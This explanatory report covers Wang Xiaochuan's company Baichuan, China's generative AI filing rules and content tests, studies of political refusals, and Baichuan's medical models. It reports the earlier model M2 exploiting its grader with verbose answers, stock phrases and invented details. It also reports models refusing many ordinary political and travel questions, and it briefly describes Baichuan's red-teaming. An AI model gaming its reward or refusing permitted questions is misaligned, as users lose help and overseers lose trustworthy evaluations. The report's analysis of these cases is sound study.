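# Wang Xiaochuan on the Regulation and Safety of Chinese Generative AI

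## Wang Xiaochuan, Baichuan and China's 2023 rules for generative AI

Wang Xiaochuan (王小川), born in Chengdu in 1978, is a Chinese internet entrepreneur best known for the search engine Sogou and for Baichuan, an AI company in Beijing. He studied computer science at Tsinghua University and launched Sogou's search service in 2004 while working for the web portal Sohu. He became Sogou's chief executive in 2010 and listed the company in New York in 2017. He resigned in October 2021, when the internet group Tencent took over Sogou, and wrote that he hoped to spend the next twenty years on health care and the life sciences. After ChatGPT appeared, he went into general AI first, founding Baichuan on 10 April 2023 to build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He turned the company wholly to medicine in 2025.

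Wang lost his co-founders over that change of course. According to 达摩财经's *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026), a Chinese business report, he had first aimed to be one step slower than OpenAI in ideals and three steps faster in putting the technology to use. When he stopped competing in general models, almost all the other founders objected because the company was giving up a large market and complicating its path to the capital markets. Hong Tao, who ran the commercial side, left in December 2024. Three more followed in 2025, and the last, Ru Liyun, had reportedly left by July 2026. Baichuan was still making general chatbots when it went through China's new approval process in August 2023. It now offers an "AI family doctor" app, Bai Xiaoyi (百小医), and a language model for clinical work, Baichuan-M4.

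### What the Interim Measures require

One day after Wang founded Baichuan, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. Companies had until 10 May to comment, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's commentary *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)* (2023). The final rules are the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC adopted them on 23 May, less than two weeks after comments closed, but published them only in July, jointly with six other government bodies. They took effect on 15 August 2023.

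Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there are exempt. Baichuan could therefore train a model, test it in-house and let its own staff use it without coming under these rules. Selling access to other firms could bring it under them, because Article 22 counts an organisation as a provider even if it supplies the service through a programming interface (API).

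Article 4 sets content rules for both providers and users. They must uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve civic values, which includes patriotism and the rule of law. The article bans output that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the national image, or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. It also bans violence, pornography, and false and harmful information that other laws already prohibit. Under its less political clauses, providers must act against discrimination in training data and algorithms, must not endanger anyone's physical or mental health, and must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. The clauses on health and accuracy matter more for Baichuan now that it gives medical advice than they did when it offered a chatbot.

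Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible as a *producer* of online content. This gives the company more responsibility than a website that hosts other people's writing. Its legal position is close to an author's, although it cannot know in advance what its model will generate. Where personal information is involved, the company also has the duties of a data processor.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault by further training or other means, and report to the authorities. If the provider finds that someone is using the service for illegal activity, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report that as well.

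Article 17 requires a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before entering the market, under rules that date from 2021. Officials may also inspect a service later, and Article 19 requires the provider to explain the source and size of its training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works.

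Article 21 of the Interim Measures directs authorities to punish violations under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and similar statutes. Only where those laws have no provision can authorities use the Measures' own sanctions. They can then issue a warning, criticize the provider publicly or order it to correct the fault within a deadline, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Violations can also lead to criminal liability.

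### What changed between April and July

The April draft was much harsher than the final version. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023) and *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023), both from the week the final version was published, compare the two point by point. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) describes the change in penalties.

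| Matter | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public in China has no access |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch | Services able to sway opinion or mobilise people; no explicit "before" |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Provider ensures its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to improve them |
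| Preventing a repeat of illegal output | Retraining within three months | Retraining, with no deadline |
| Users' identity | Real-name check | No such clause |
| Penalties | Include fines and termination of service | Neither; other laws still apply |

The accuracy clause probably mattered most to developers. No company in 2023 could guarantee that a language model would produce only true statements, so the draft would have put every provider in breach from its first day. A company can, however, meet an obligation to take effective measures.

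Some of the changes softened the rules less than they appear to. Jia and Wang inferred from the missing real-name clause that people could now technically use chatbots anonymously, but Duan and colleagues cautioned that other internet rules may still require identity checks. Duan and colleagues overstate one concession themselves when they describe the duty to stop generating illegal content as deleted. Article 14 as issued keeps that duty and drops only the three-month limit. The Interim Measures contain no fines, but fines are still possible under the Cybersecurity Law or the data laws. The political prohibitions of Article 4 also stayed, as Jia and Wang point out.

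*China's censors back down on generative AI*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, attributes the regulator's retreat to public comments and industry concerns at a time when countries were racing to build the strongest models. Lobbying also played a part. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, said in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) that some influential technology companies had succeeded in changing Chinese policies at the draft stage. The list of issuing bodies suggests that industry's concerns influenced the final rules. The CAC wrote the April draft alone, but the July text was issued jointly with the state planning commission and the ministries of industry and of science, which are responsible for promoting growth. The Japanese legal study *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025) calls the result a sharp turn from control towards innovation.

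### Filing in August 2023

The procedure is called *bei'an* (备案), which means putting something on record. A week after the Interim Measures took effect, 解 and 赵 (2023) explained what it involved to clients of the law firm Han Kun in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

A company first had to decide whether the rules applied to its service. The lawyers advised reading them broadly. A product sold only to businesses could count as public if those businesses offered it to their own customers, and so could a test version with enough testers. A company that only put someone else's model in its own app could also be a provider. The Interim Measures do not define influence on public opinion, but judging by practice, almost any service that was open to unspecified users, or that had comment and posting functions, might count as having it.

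The company then filed its algorithm through an online system run by the CAC. It first had to register itself and submit a document setting out who was responsible for algorithm safety and under what internal rules. It could then enter the algorithm and the product, along with its own assessment of the algorithm's safety. The regulator had thirty working days by law, but officials often asked for more material, and 解 and 赵 put the usual time at two to three months, with results published in batches.

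The security assessment was a separate and less clear process. The CAC examined staffing, internal rules, data security, account management and content review, but had issued no detailed instructions for generative AI. The police ran their own assessment through another website, under rules from 2018, and the industry ministry had a third for telecoms businesses. It was unclear at the time whether the three would merge.

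In practice, filing worked as an approval, although the written rules appeared to let companies launch first. The algorithm rules allow a provider to file within ten working days after it starts a service, and the July text had dropped the draft's explicit requirement to finish filing beforehand. The large developers still filed before launching. Alibaba Cloud, for example, said at the end of August that it had applied and was waiting to open its chatbot, Fan (2023) reported in *AI-powered LLMs now open to public*. The market had also had a warning on 31 July, when, according to 解 and 赵, a leading app store operator said it was removing nearly a hundred ChatGPT-related apps that lacked the licences needed in China.

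The terms have since become more distinct. A later guide from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, separates algorithm filing from model filing, which goes from the provincial regulator to the national one. It also describes a lighter registration for services that call a model someone else has already filed. Official totals of "filed services" refer to model filing.

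### The first batch

On 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the Interim Measures took effect, the first approved services opened to the public. Approval normally took two to three months, so either these companies had begun the process well before 15 August or officials had handled their applications faster than usual.

Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists eight organisations. Five were in Beijing: Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Baichuan, which was less than five months old. The other three, SenseTime, MiniMax and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, were in Shanghai.

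Global Times' *China approves first batch of AI language models* (2023) and Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* both count eleven approvals rather than eight, though neither names all eleven. The most likely explanation is that the shorter list left out approvals handled outside Beijing and Shanghai. All eight organisations on it come from those two cities, and Fan reported that Alibaba Cloud expected local departments to publish the names. iFlytek, a speech-technology company based in Hefei, told the press that day that it was also in the first batch, although Pandaily listed it as absent. If iFlytek was right, it was one of three organisations missing from the shorter list, and the other two remain to be identified.

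Baichuan announced its launch in a statement on the messaging platform WeChat, according to Goh, a Reuters reporter. The company said that it had completed its filing under the Interim Measures and that its model was open to the public from that day. Anyone could try the model on the company's website, for factual questions and for writing. Registration was free, according to Yicai, a business news service. The statement, as reported, contains no opinion of the rules.

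No remark by Wang on the Interim Measures or the approval has come to light. On the day of the approval, Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said his company stood to gain feedback from hundreds of millions of users. Wang's closest comment came earlier that month, when Baichuan began testing its third model, Baichuan-53B. *Baichuan Intelligence releases third large model* reports that he told the media the United States had clearly embraced open-source models while China's landscape remained uncertain, and that the race still had room for companies other than the giants. He was talking about competition, so the comment does not show his view of the regulator.

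Baichuan kept publishing open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and run. On 6 September, a week after the approval, it released versions of Baichuan 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, free for commercial use, according to Yuan's *Chinese AI startup Baichuan announces open-source Baichuan 2*. The Interim Measures have no article on publishing weights. They impose duties on whoever offers a service to the public, so a firm that built a public chatbot on Baichuan 2 would itself become a provider.

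### Filings since then

Few services were on the list in 2023, but the number soon grew. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports CAC figures of 64 services by December 2023, 188 by the following August and 302 by the end of 2024. Another 446 in 2025 brought the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

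The latest count comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November 2026. By 31 October, 1,245 services had completed filing, and local regulators had registered another 955 applications that run on filed models. Of the filings, 133 were completed in September and October, more than twice the number for all of 2023. Applications already online must now display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. The notice gives no figure for submissions that regulators refused or companies withdrew, so the totals are a poor measure of how strict the review is.

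## Content safety: what the rules require and what Baichuan did

When Baichuan filed its model in August 2023, the regulator had not yet explained in detail how a company should show that its output was acceptable. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, provided that detail on 29 February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The document sets out how a provider should test its service and what to put in the assessment report that accompanies a filing. Baichuan, Baidu, Zhipu AI, SenseTime and MiniMax, all approved in the first batch, helped draft these requirements for later applicants.

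### How a provider tests its service

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are breaches of "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert the state, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, and five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement. Seven are harms to other people, such as damage to their health, reputation or privacy. The remaining two, grossly inaccurate content and content too unreliable to help the user, apply to services with higher safety requirements, including medical information services.

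The provider prepares three sets of questions. The largest has at least 2,000 and tests the model's answers for all 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, on the political and discrimination risks. The last has at least 500 that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Without the last set, a model could pass by refusing anything sensitive. The provider also keeps a library of keywords for filtering, ideally 10,000 or more, and should update it weekly.

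| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 100 bad answers |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | 160 bad items |

These pass marks apply to the whole sample, not to each risk, so a model can pass even if it fails every question on one risk. Suppose that 50 of a provider's 2,000 questions, the recommended minimum, concern separatism. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model could get all 25 wrong and still be allowed 75 more failures. In the refusal test, the minimum is 20 questions on separatism out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. The model could answer all 12 and remain within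 its limit of 15.

A provider may run the tests itself or hire someone else. At least three senior people, including the company's legal representative, must sign an in-house report, and the company has to explain any requirement it fails. TC260-003 also tells providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. It doesn't list any of these dangers among the 31 risks or set a test for them.

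One provision, for models built for a single field, suits Baichuan's present business. The provider may leave unrelated subjects out of the set the model must answer, but should then add them to the set it must refuse. A medical model can therefore meet the standard by refusing all questions about Chinese history.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the pass marks, and extends the question sets to every language and medium that a service supports. Providers must now check their models for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Models that run on a user's device need a keyword filter and security updates. The standard loosens one rule. Providers now decide how many forbidden prompts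 a user may enter before they act against that user, whereas TC260-003 set the limit at three in a row or five in a day. Baichuan is not among the drafters this time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear whether the stricter parts can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

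### The safety work on Baichuan 2

*Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), published five months before TC260-003, describes how the company tried to make its open-weight models safe. Wang is one of several dozen authors, listed alphabetically. The paper's safety claims are the company's collective account, not a personal statement by him.

Baichuan began steering the model's values through the training data, before it taught the model to chat. It used rules and models to remove violence, pornography, racial discrimination and hate speech from the data. It also collected several million Chinese and English web pages, from hundreds of reputable sites, on subjects such as policy, law, vulnerable groups and "traditional virtues", and sampled these pages more often in training than their number alone would warrant.

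Baichuan next red-teamed its chat model. Ten internet security specialists wrote the first prompts, covering six types of attack and more than 100 categories of safety values, and produced about 1,000 annotated examples. They then guided 50 contract workers in attacking an early version of the model, which yielded 200,000 attack prompts. Baichuan used these prompts to generate answers of varying safety for further training.

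In the first stage of that training, Baichuan used direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to fix particular weaknesses with little data. In the second, it trained a reward model to score answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the chat model learned to produce answers that scored well. According to Yang and colleagues, harmlessness improved substantially while helpfulness stayed about the same, but they show this only in a chart that gives no numbers.

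Baichuan's two base models, which had no chat training, did slightly better than Meta's LLaMA 2 on Toxigen, a test of hateful text about 13 minority groups. Lower scores are better, and Baichuan's were 11.48 and 11.72, against 12.28 and 13.24 for LLaMA 2.

For the chat models, the company wrote its own test. Annotators composed 1,400 prompts in seven categories, and Baichuan expanded them by machine to 70,000. Its larger model came first with an average safety score of 97.5%, ahead of 93.6% for Vicuna, the best rival. Almost all of that lead came from a single category, "sensitive topics", as separating it from the other six shows:

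| Chat model | Sensitive topics | Average of the other six categories |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2, 13 billion parameters | 87.1% | 99.1% |
| Baichuan 2, 7 billion parameters | 78.2% | 98.1% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 61.0% | 98.9% |
| ChatGLM 2, 6 billion | 61.8% | 98.1% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 53.4% | 98.7% |

The larger Baichuan model scored barely higher than Vicuna on insults, discrimination, crime, health and privacy, and the smaller one scored lower. The sensitive topics include racial hatred, international politics, legal loopholes and relations between people and AI. The sample prompts include whether the model supports hegemonism and whether humans or AI are smarter. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they graded the answers, so the high score on sensitive topics could reflect good judgement or simply more caution. They concede that some safety measures may seem over-cautious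 and make the model less useful. They also warn that the model can still produce biased or harmful text, and that outdated knowledge is a problem in medicine and law.

### What filing leaves open once the weights are public

Filing covers a service, and many of the safeguards that make a service compliant, such as the provider's keyword filter, the staff who monitor output and the power to suspend a user, do not come with a downloaded model. Baichuan 2's chat versions included safety training, but the only safeguard in the base versions, which the company also published, was the filtering of their training data. Anyone with the weights of either could retrain the model, and the company had no technical means of stopping them. In its paper, Baichuan encouraged users to act responsibly and said it hoped that openness would help other researchers improve safety.

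TC260 closed part of this gap in 2024 by requiring any provider that builds its service on another company's foundation model to use one that the other company has filed. The rule keeps unfiled models out of public services in China, but it does not cover private use or services abroad, which the Interim Measures exempt. The requirements of the 2025 national standard do not include this rule.

In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, a study in Japan, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found that retraining can change a model's behaviour a great deal. They tested 17 Chinese open-weight models, four models that Japanese companies had built on Alibaba's Qwen, and four of Meta's Llama models. They asked each model 300 questions in Chinese about overthrowing the political system, harming national security or the national image, and separatism. The questions came from a set that the China Electronics Standardization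 Institute, which helped draft the standard TC260-003, had published with Fudan University to accompany it. A program then searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "as an AI language model".

The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of the questions, the Japanese derivatives on 11.7% and the Llama models on 5.8%. Two of the four derivatives never refused, one refused 11% of the time and the last 35.7%, close to the Chinese average. One derivative, asked about organising divisive activity in Taiwan, replied that the island was an inseparable part of China. The companies had trained all four derivatives further on Japanese text, so Ito and Takaguchi could not explain why the political behaviour disappeared from two and remained in the others. The regulator cannot predict this from a filing either, because it reviews a service before other people alter the underlying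 model.

Chinese industry has acknowledged the issue in a voluntary pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Signatories commit to adopting "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", setting up safety teams and having red-teamers test models before release. The first seventeen companies signed in December 2024. They included Baidu, Zhipu AI, SenseTime, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business, which left Baichuan as the only one of the six companies on the shorter list of August 2023 approvals that was missing. The alliance's list covers only the first signatories and includes no reasons for any company's absence.

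The pledge has no legal force, but signing it may still matter. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that the industry ministry guides the alliance and that the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He finds the pledge very similar to the commitments that mostly Western companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to define dangerous capabilities in advance and plan how to respond if a model reached them, while the Chinese pledge focuses more on securing data and infrastructure.

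### Clear duties and evasive answers

The case for China's tests rests largely on predictability. Article 4 of the Interim Measures prohibits harm to the "national image", a phrase that could cover almost any criticism. A list of 31 risks and a known pass mark give a start-up clearer guidance. The 2025 standard cites new risks from the wide use of generative AI as the reason for common baselines, and companies have their own reasons to want them. Ito and Takaguchi recount that iFlytek's shares fell by nearly 10% in October 2023 after its model generated text calling Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant". The limit on needless refusals also protects users, at least in principle.

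Critics object that such a system teaches models to avoid political questions. The best evidence comes from Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, which the journal PNAS Nexus published in 2026. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in up to 100 separate conversations per model. The questions covered protests, dissidents and blocked Wikipedia pages, along with 30 less sensitive subjects. Baichuan's model refused more than any other:

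| Model | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 10% |
| American models | 0 to 2.8% |

CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* gives the Chinese range as 30 to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM. The ChatGLM version was the only one of the four to predate the Interim Measures, so its low figure fits the view that regulation caused the refusals. Pan and Xu caution, however, that the model's academic origins could also explain the figure.

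The researchers tried to rule out other causes. If Chinese training data were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should have refused much less in English. They did refuse less, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The two groups were much closer on the 30 less sensitive subjects, so a general lack of ability cannot account for the refusals either. The study is observational, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that regulation was the cause.

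Baichuan's model tended to refuse questions rather than answer them falsely. It gave completely inaccurate answers 8.3% of the time, about as often as the American models, while DeepSeek did so in about 22% of cases. However, a model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to be wrong. One of the four Chinese models, which the study does not identify, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. A test of refusals would count that answer as a response, even though it leaves the user worse off than no answer.

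Ito and Takaguchi got very different results for Baichuan. In the first generation, the 7-billion-parameter model refused or hedged on none of the questions, and the 13-billion-parameter model on 34.7%. The two Baichuan 2 models did so on 5% and 8.7%. These figures do not contradict the 60%, because the two studies used different questions and searched for different phrases. Pan and Xu also reached the models through programming interfaces, where a company can add filters that downloaded weights lack, though it is not known whether Baichuan did. Ito and Takaguchi do not specify whether they tested base or chat versions, which could account for much of the spread.

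The thresholds in TC260-003 cannot have caused Baichuan's refusals, since Pan and Xu tested a 2023 version of its model, which predates the standard, but they may well preserve such behaviour. The 5% limit on needless refusals applies only to questions that the provider has chosen for the set its model should answer. A company can fill that set with officially accepted topics and leave out dissidents and protests, so the limit does little to discourage evasion on the topics where it is most common.

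The companies test their own models, and the regulator checks them too. Pan and Xu quote research from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, according to which specialised CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. They also quote the CAC's report on a campaign against the misuse of AI that ran from April to July 2025. In it, the CAC credits Baichuan with dropping questionable data sources and adopting strict standards for collecting web pages.

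Pan and Xu think these refusals probably do the most harm to users who know little about Chinese politics, because those users are looking for basic facts rather than testing the system. The refusals can also extend to harmless subjects. DeepSeek refused to give the two researchers travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

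## Medical AI: Wang's case for wider use and the objections to it

Wang Xiaochuan's case for medical AI starts from the shortage of good doctors. He believes that a doctor working with AI can do better than one working alone. If he is right on both counts, a hospital that keeps AI out is harming its current patients.

*Medical expert's concern about AI sparks discussion* (Wei, 2026) describes chronic understaffing and heavy patient loads at China's primary-level hospitals. But the places that most need doctors are not usually the first to get AI. Wu You of Tsinghua University's medical school told Wei that it tends to start in top-tier hospitals and spread to regional groups, rather than going straight to community health centres and rural clinics.

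There is also some evidence that AI can help doctors. At a hospital in Ningbo, a program called PANDA looks for signs of pancreatic cancer in routine CT scans. The hospital told Wei that PANDA had reviewed more than 180,000 scans and flagged over 20 cancers that had initially gone unnoticed, or about one for every 9,000 scans. Wei gives no figure for false alarms, so it is unclear how much unnecessary follow-up the program caused. Reading scans is also a much narrower job than the consultations Baichuan wants its models to handle.

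### The dispute with Zhang Wenhong

On 10 January 2026, Zhang Wenhong told a forum in Hong Kong, "I refuse to introduce artificial intelligence into hospital medical record systems." Zhang directs the infectious diseases department at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai and became widely known during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Zhang uses AI himself and is confident that he can tell when it is wrong, but he worries about doctors who have not yet learned to do so. He argued that if AI output becomes the default "standard answer" in diagnosis and treatment, young doctors may never develop their own judgement. They would then be unable to tell whether the AI's conclusions were correct, or to manage the complex cases that it cannot handle.

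Wang replied later that month, according to *Renowned Chinese Doctor's Refusal to Integrate AI Into Medical Record System* (Liu, 2026). He said the answer to Zhang's worry was to change how doctors use AI. The AI should remind them of what they may have missed and check their reasoning and the results of treatment. In this arrangement, which Wang called "AI safeguarding doctors", the young doctor thinks first and the AI then checks. Patients would suffer fewer missed and mistaken diagnoses, and doctors would learn from the feedback.

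He also argued on moral grounds that "the growth of doctors cannot come at the expense of current patients." He added that the best models had matched doctors in diagnostic thoroughness and in avoiding made-up statements, and might surpass them. Wang said he would contact Zhang and was open to further talks.

Wang had a commercial interest in the question. On 22 January, the day before Liu's report appeared, Baichuan launched its M3 Plus model and offered Chinese healthcare institutions free access to it, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model M3 Plus with “Evidence Anchoring” Technology* (2026).

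### Does checking protect a young doctor's skill?

Wang's proposal addresses part of Zhang's worry. A trainee who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's has done the reasoning, and then gets feedback that a busy senior doctor may not have time to give. But this only works if the software hides the AI's diagnosis until the trainee has entered one. If the AI's diagnosis is already in the record when the trainee opens it, many trainees will read it first and agree with it instead of checking it.

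Baichuan's own showcase for its latest model, M4, partly reverses the order, because the AI takes the patient's history before the doctor does. 杨 (2026), in *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4*, retells the company's story of a user whose foot hurt late at night. M4 asked ten rounds of questions, suspected gout, advised a visit to a rheumatology clinic and put the history and symptoms on a card for the doctor. The doctor confirmed gout after questioning and examining the patient again. The card probably saved time, but taking a history is one of the skills a trainee has to learn.

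It is harder to decide what trainees should do when the AI disagrees with them. Trainees learn well from feedback only if they can recognise a bad correction, and Zhang fears young doctors will never acquire that ability. Wang's claim that AI may be more thorough than doctors makes this worse, because a trainee who believes it has good reason to defer to the AI every time.

Neither man cited data on lost skill in these reports. A good test would assign some trainees to see the AI's answer first, others to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, and a third group to work without AI. After some months, all would diagnose new cases without AI. If those who had committed first did as well as those who had never used AI, that would support Wang's reply.

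His moral argument also has a gap. If Zhang is right, the harm falls on the patients today's trainees will treat in ten or twenty years, and a rule that counts only current patients leaves them out.

Wang has a stronger practical argument, which is that doctors can still use AI when it is kept out of the record system. In a survey of 528 doctors, 98.5% had used AI in the previous three months, and 81.4% had used Doubao, ByteDance's general chatbot, according to 罗亦丹 (2026), in *AI“无照行医”，责任不能“无人认领”*, a Beijing News commentary. If those figures are typical, Zhang's ban leaves trainees free to ask a chatbot on their phones, where no hospital controls whether they think about the case before asking.

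### How Baichuan tries to reduce the risk

Baichuan released M3 in January 2026 and M4, developed with researchers from Tsinghua University, in June. The company has described M3's training in more detail than M4's, in *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which lists Wang among its "experts and advisors".

A language model tends to answer even when the patient has left out something important. Baichuan therefore trained M3 with simulated patients who volunteer little information, and split each consultation into four stages: asking questions, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and reaching a final diagnosis. Only conversations that scored well enough at one stage went on to the next.

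The training also penalises individual bad steps. Suppose a conversation scores 0.8 out of 1 and similar attempts average 0.7. The model learns to repeat most of what it did. But if it asked the same question twice, the training multiplies the score for that step by about 0.1. The result, about 0.08, is far below the average, so the model learns to drop the repeated question.

Another language model does most of the scoring, checking each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. The previous model, M2, had learned to exploit fixed criteria with long-winded answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details. For M3, Baichuan added criteria that change during training. An AI agent looks for faults in high-scoring answers and drafts new rules against them, and human experts review the drafts. The company retires a rule once the model consistently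 follows it.

A separate system checks facts. It breaks an answer into individual claims, searches medical guidelines and other authoritative sources, and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. Dou and colleagues found that strict penalties for errors could make a model say less, so they scale the factual penalty according to the answer's score on the other criteria. The penalty is close to zero when that score is below 0.75 and close to full strength when it is above 0.95. This protects the model's ability to learn, but false statements in poor answers go almost unpunished during training.

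The system also saves time by reusing earlier verdicts on claims that look alike. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it may treat two claims with slightly different drug doses as the same. They use a further step to reduce the effect of such errors, but a small difference in dose can matter a great deal.

With M3 Plus, Baichuan added what it calls evidence anchoring, which links each medical conclusion to the passage that supports it, so a doctor can check one paragraph instead of a whole paper. 杨 reports that, according to Baichuan's announcement, M4 looks for emergencies first when it questions a patient and searches only authoritative medical sources. M4 scored 90.0 on the company's own test of citation accuracy, against 54.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 55.9 for OpenEvidence, a medical search tool.

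### What the hallucination rates measure

Baichuan has advertised a hallucination rate of 3.5% for M3, 2.6% for M3 Plus and 3.3% for M4. Only the method behind the M3 figure is clear. Dou and colleagues ran the model on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations graded against criteria written by doctors, and checked the claims in its answers. They counted a refuted claim as one error and an uncertain claim as half an error, then divided by the total number of claims. Applying that formula to their figures gives the last column:

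| Model | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high effort) | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |
| Baichuan-M2 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |
| M3 without factual training | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |

The factual training nearly halved the weighted rate and lowered the HealthBench score by only about one point, from 66.2 to 65.1. M3's lead over GPT-5.2 is less impressive. M3 made slightly more claims that the checker refuted, and it led only because it made fewer uncertain ones.

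The rate is the share of claims that were refuted, so the share of answers with an error is higher. If each answer contained 20 claims and errors fell at random, about 39% of answers would have at least one refuted claim at a rate of 2.45%. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure. The rate also counts a wrong dose the same as a trivial slip.

Baichuan wrote this test, which relies on a more careful version of the fact-checking system used to train M3. M3 may therefore have learned what this checker accepts, as well as how to be accurate. An outside test with a different checker would show how much of the improvement carries over.

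The figures for M3 Plus and M4 were probably not obtained under the same test conditions. Dou and colleagues tested M3 without search tools, while M3 Plus combines M3 with Baichuan's evidence system. GMT8 Press's *After 9 days! Banchuan Intelligence has released a new model M3 Plus* (2026) treats 3.5 and 2.6 as results of the same evaluation, but M3 Plus apparently had sources to consult. For M4, Baichuan said it had measured rival models on the same basis, with GPT-5.5 at 3.8%, but its announcement did not name the test or mention M3 Plus.

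Baichuan also called M4's 3.3% rate the lowest in the industry, which cannot be true if its own M3 Plus had already reached 2.6% under the same conditions. The most likely explanation is that M4's 3.3%, like M3's 3.5%, was measured without search, while M3 Plus reached 2.6% with search. If so, M4 is a small improvement on M3. The 3.3% and 2.6% rates do not show that M4 is less reliable than M3 Plus.

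### Comparisons with doctors

M4 scored 68.6 on HealthBench, the highest score at the time of M4's launch. Baichuan said this was more than ten points ahead of the runner-up, GPT-5.5, which would put GPT-5.5 below 58.6. Yet a few months earlier, Dou and colleagues had given the older GPT-5.2 a score of 63.3. Either OpenAI's newer model was worse at this test, or Baichuan had changed how it ran the test, so the size of M4's lead is doubtful. HealthBench also does not compare doctors with and without AI.

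Baichuan's ScanBench comes closer to a real consultation. The model or doctor being tested questions a standardised patient, chooses tests and gives a diagnosis. Each of its 303 cases has a checklist of about 29 things a doctor should find out. The doctors tested were attending physicians at leading Chinese hospitals and had at least five years' experience.

M3 scored 74.9 for its questioning, more than 20 points above the doctors. On the part covering warning signs of serious illness, it scored 75.8 against their 40.1. The test rewards coverage, which favors a model because it can go through a long list of questions without tiring. An experienced doctor may lose points for skipping a question that the case makes unnecessary. Even so, the gap on warning signs is large enough to suggest that a reminder from such a model could help.

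However, ScanBench does not test Wang's central claim that doctors using AI do better than doctors alone. It compares AI alone with doctors alone. Doctors using AI could do worse than the AI if they ignored good advice, or worse than they would alone if they accepted bad advice. ScanBench's cases also come from 12 departments that include neither paediatrics nor oncology, the two specialties Baichuan has promoted most.

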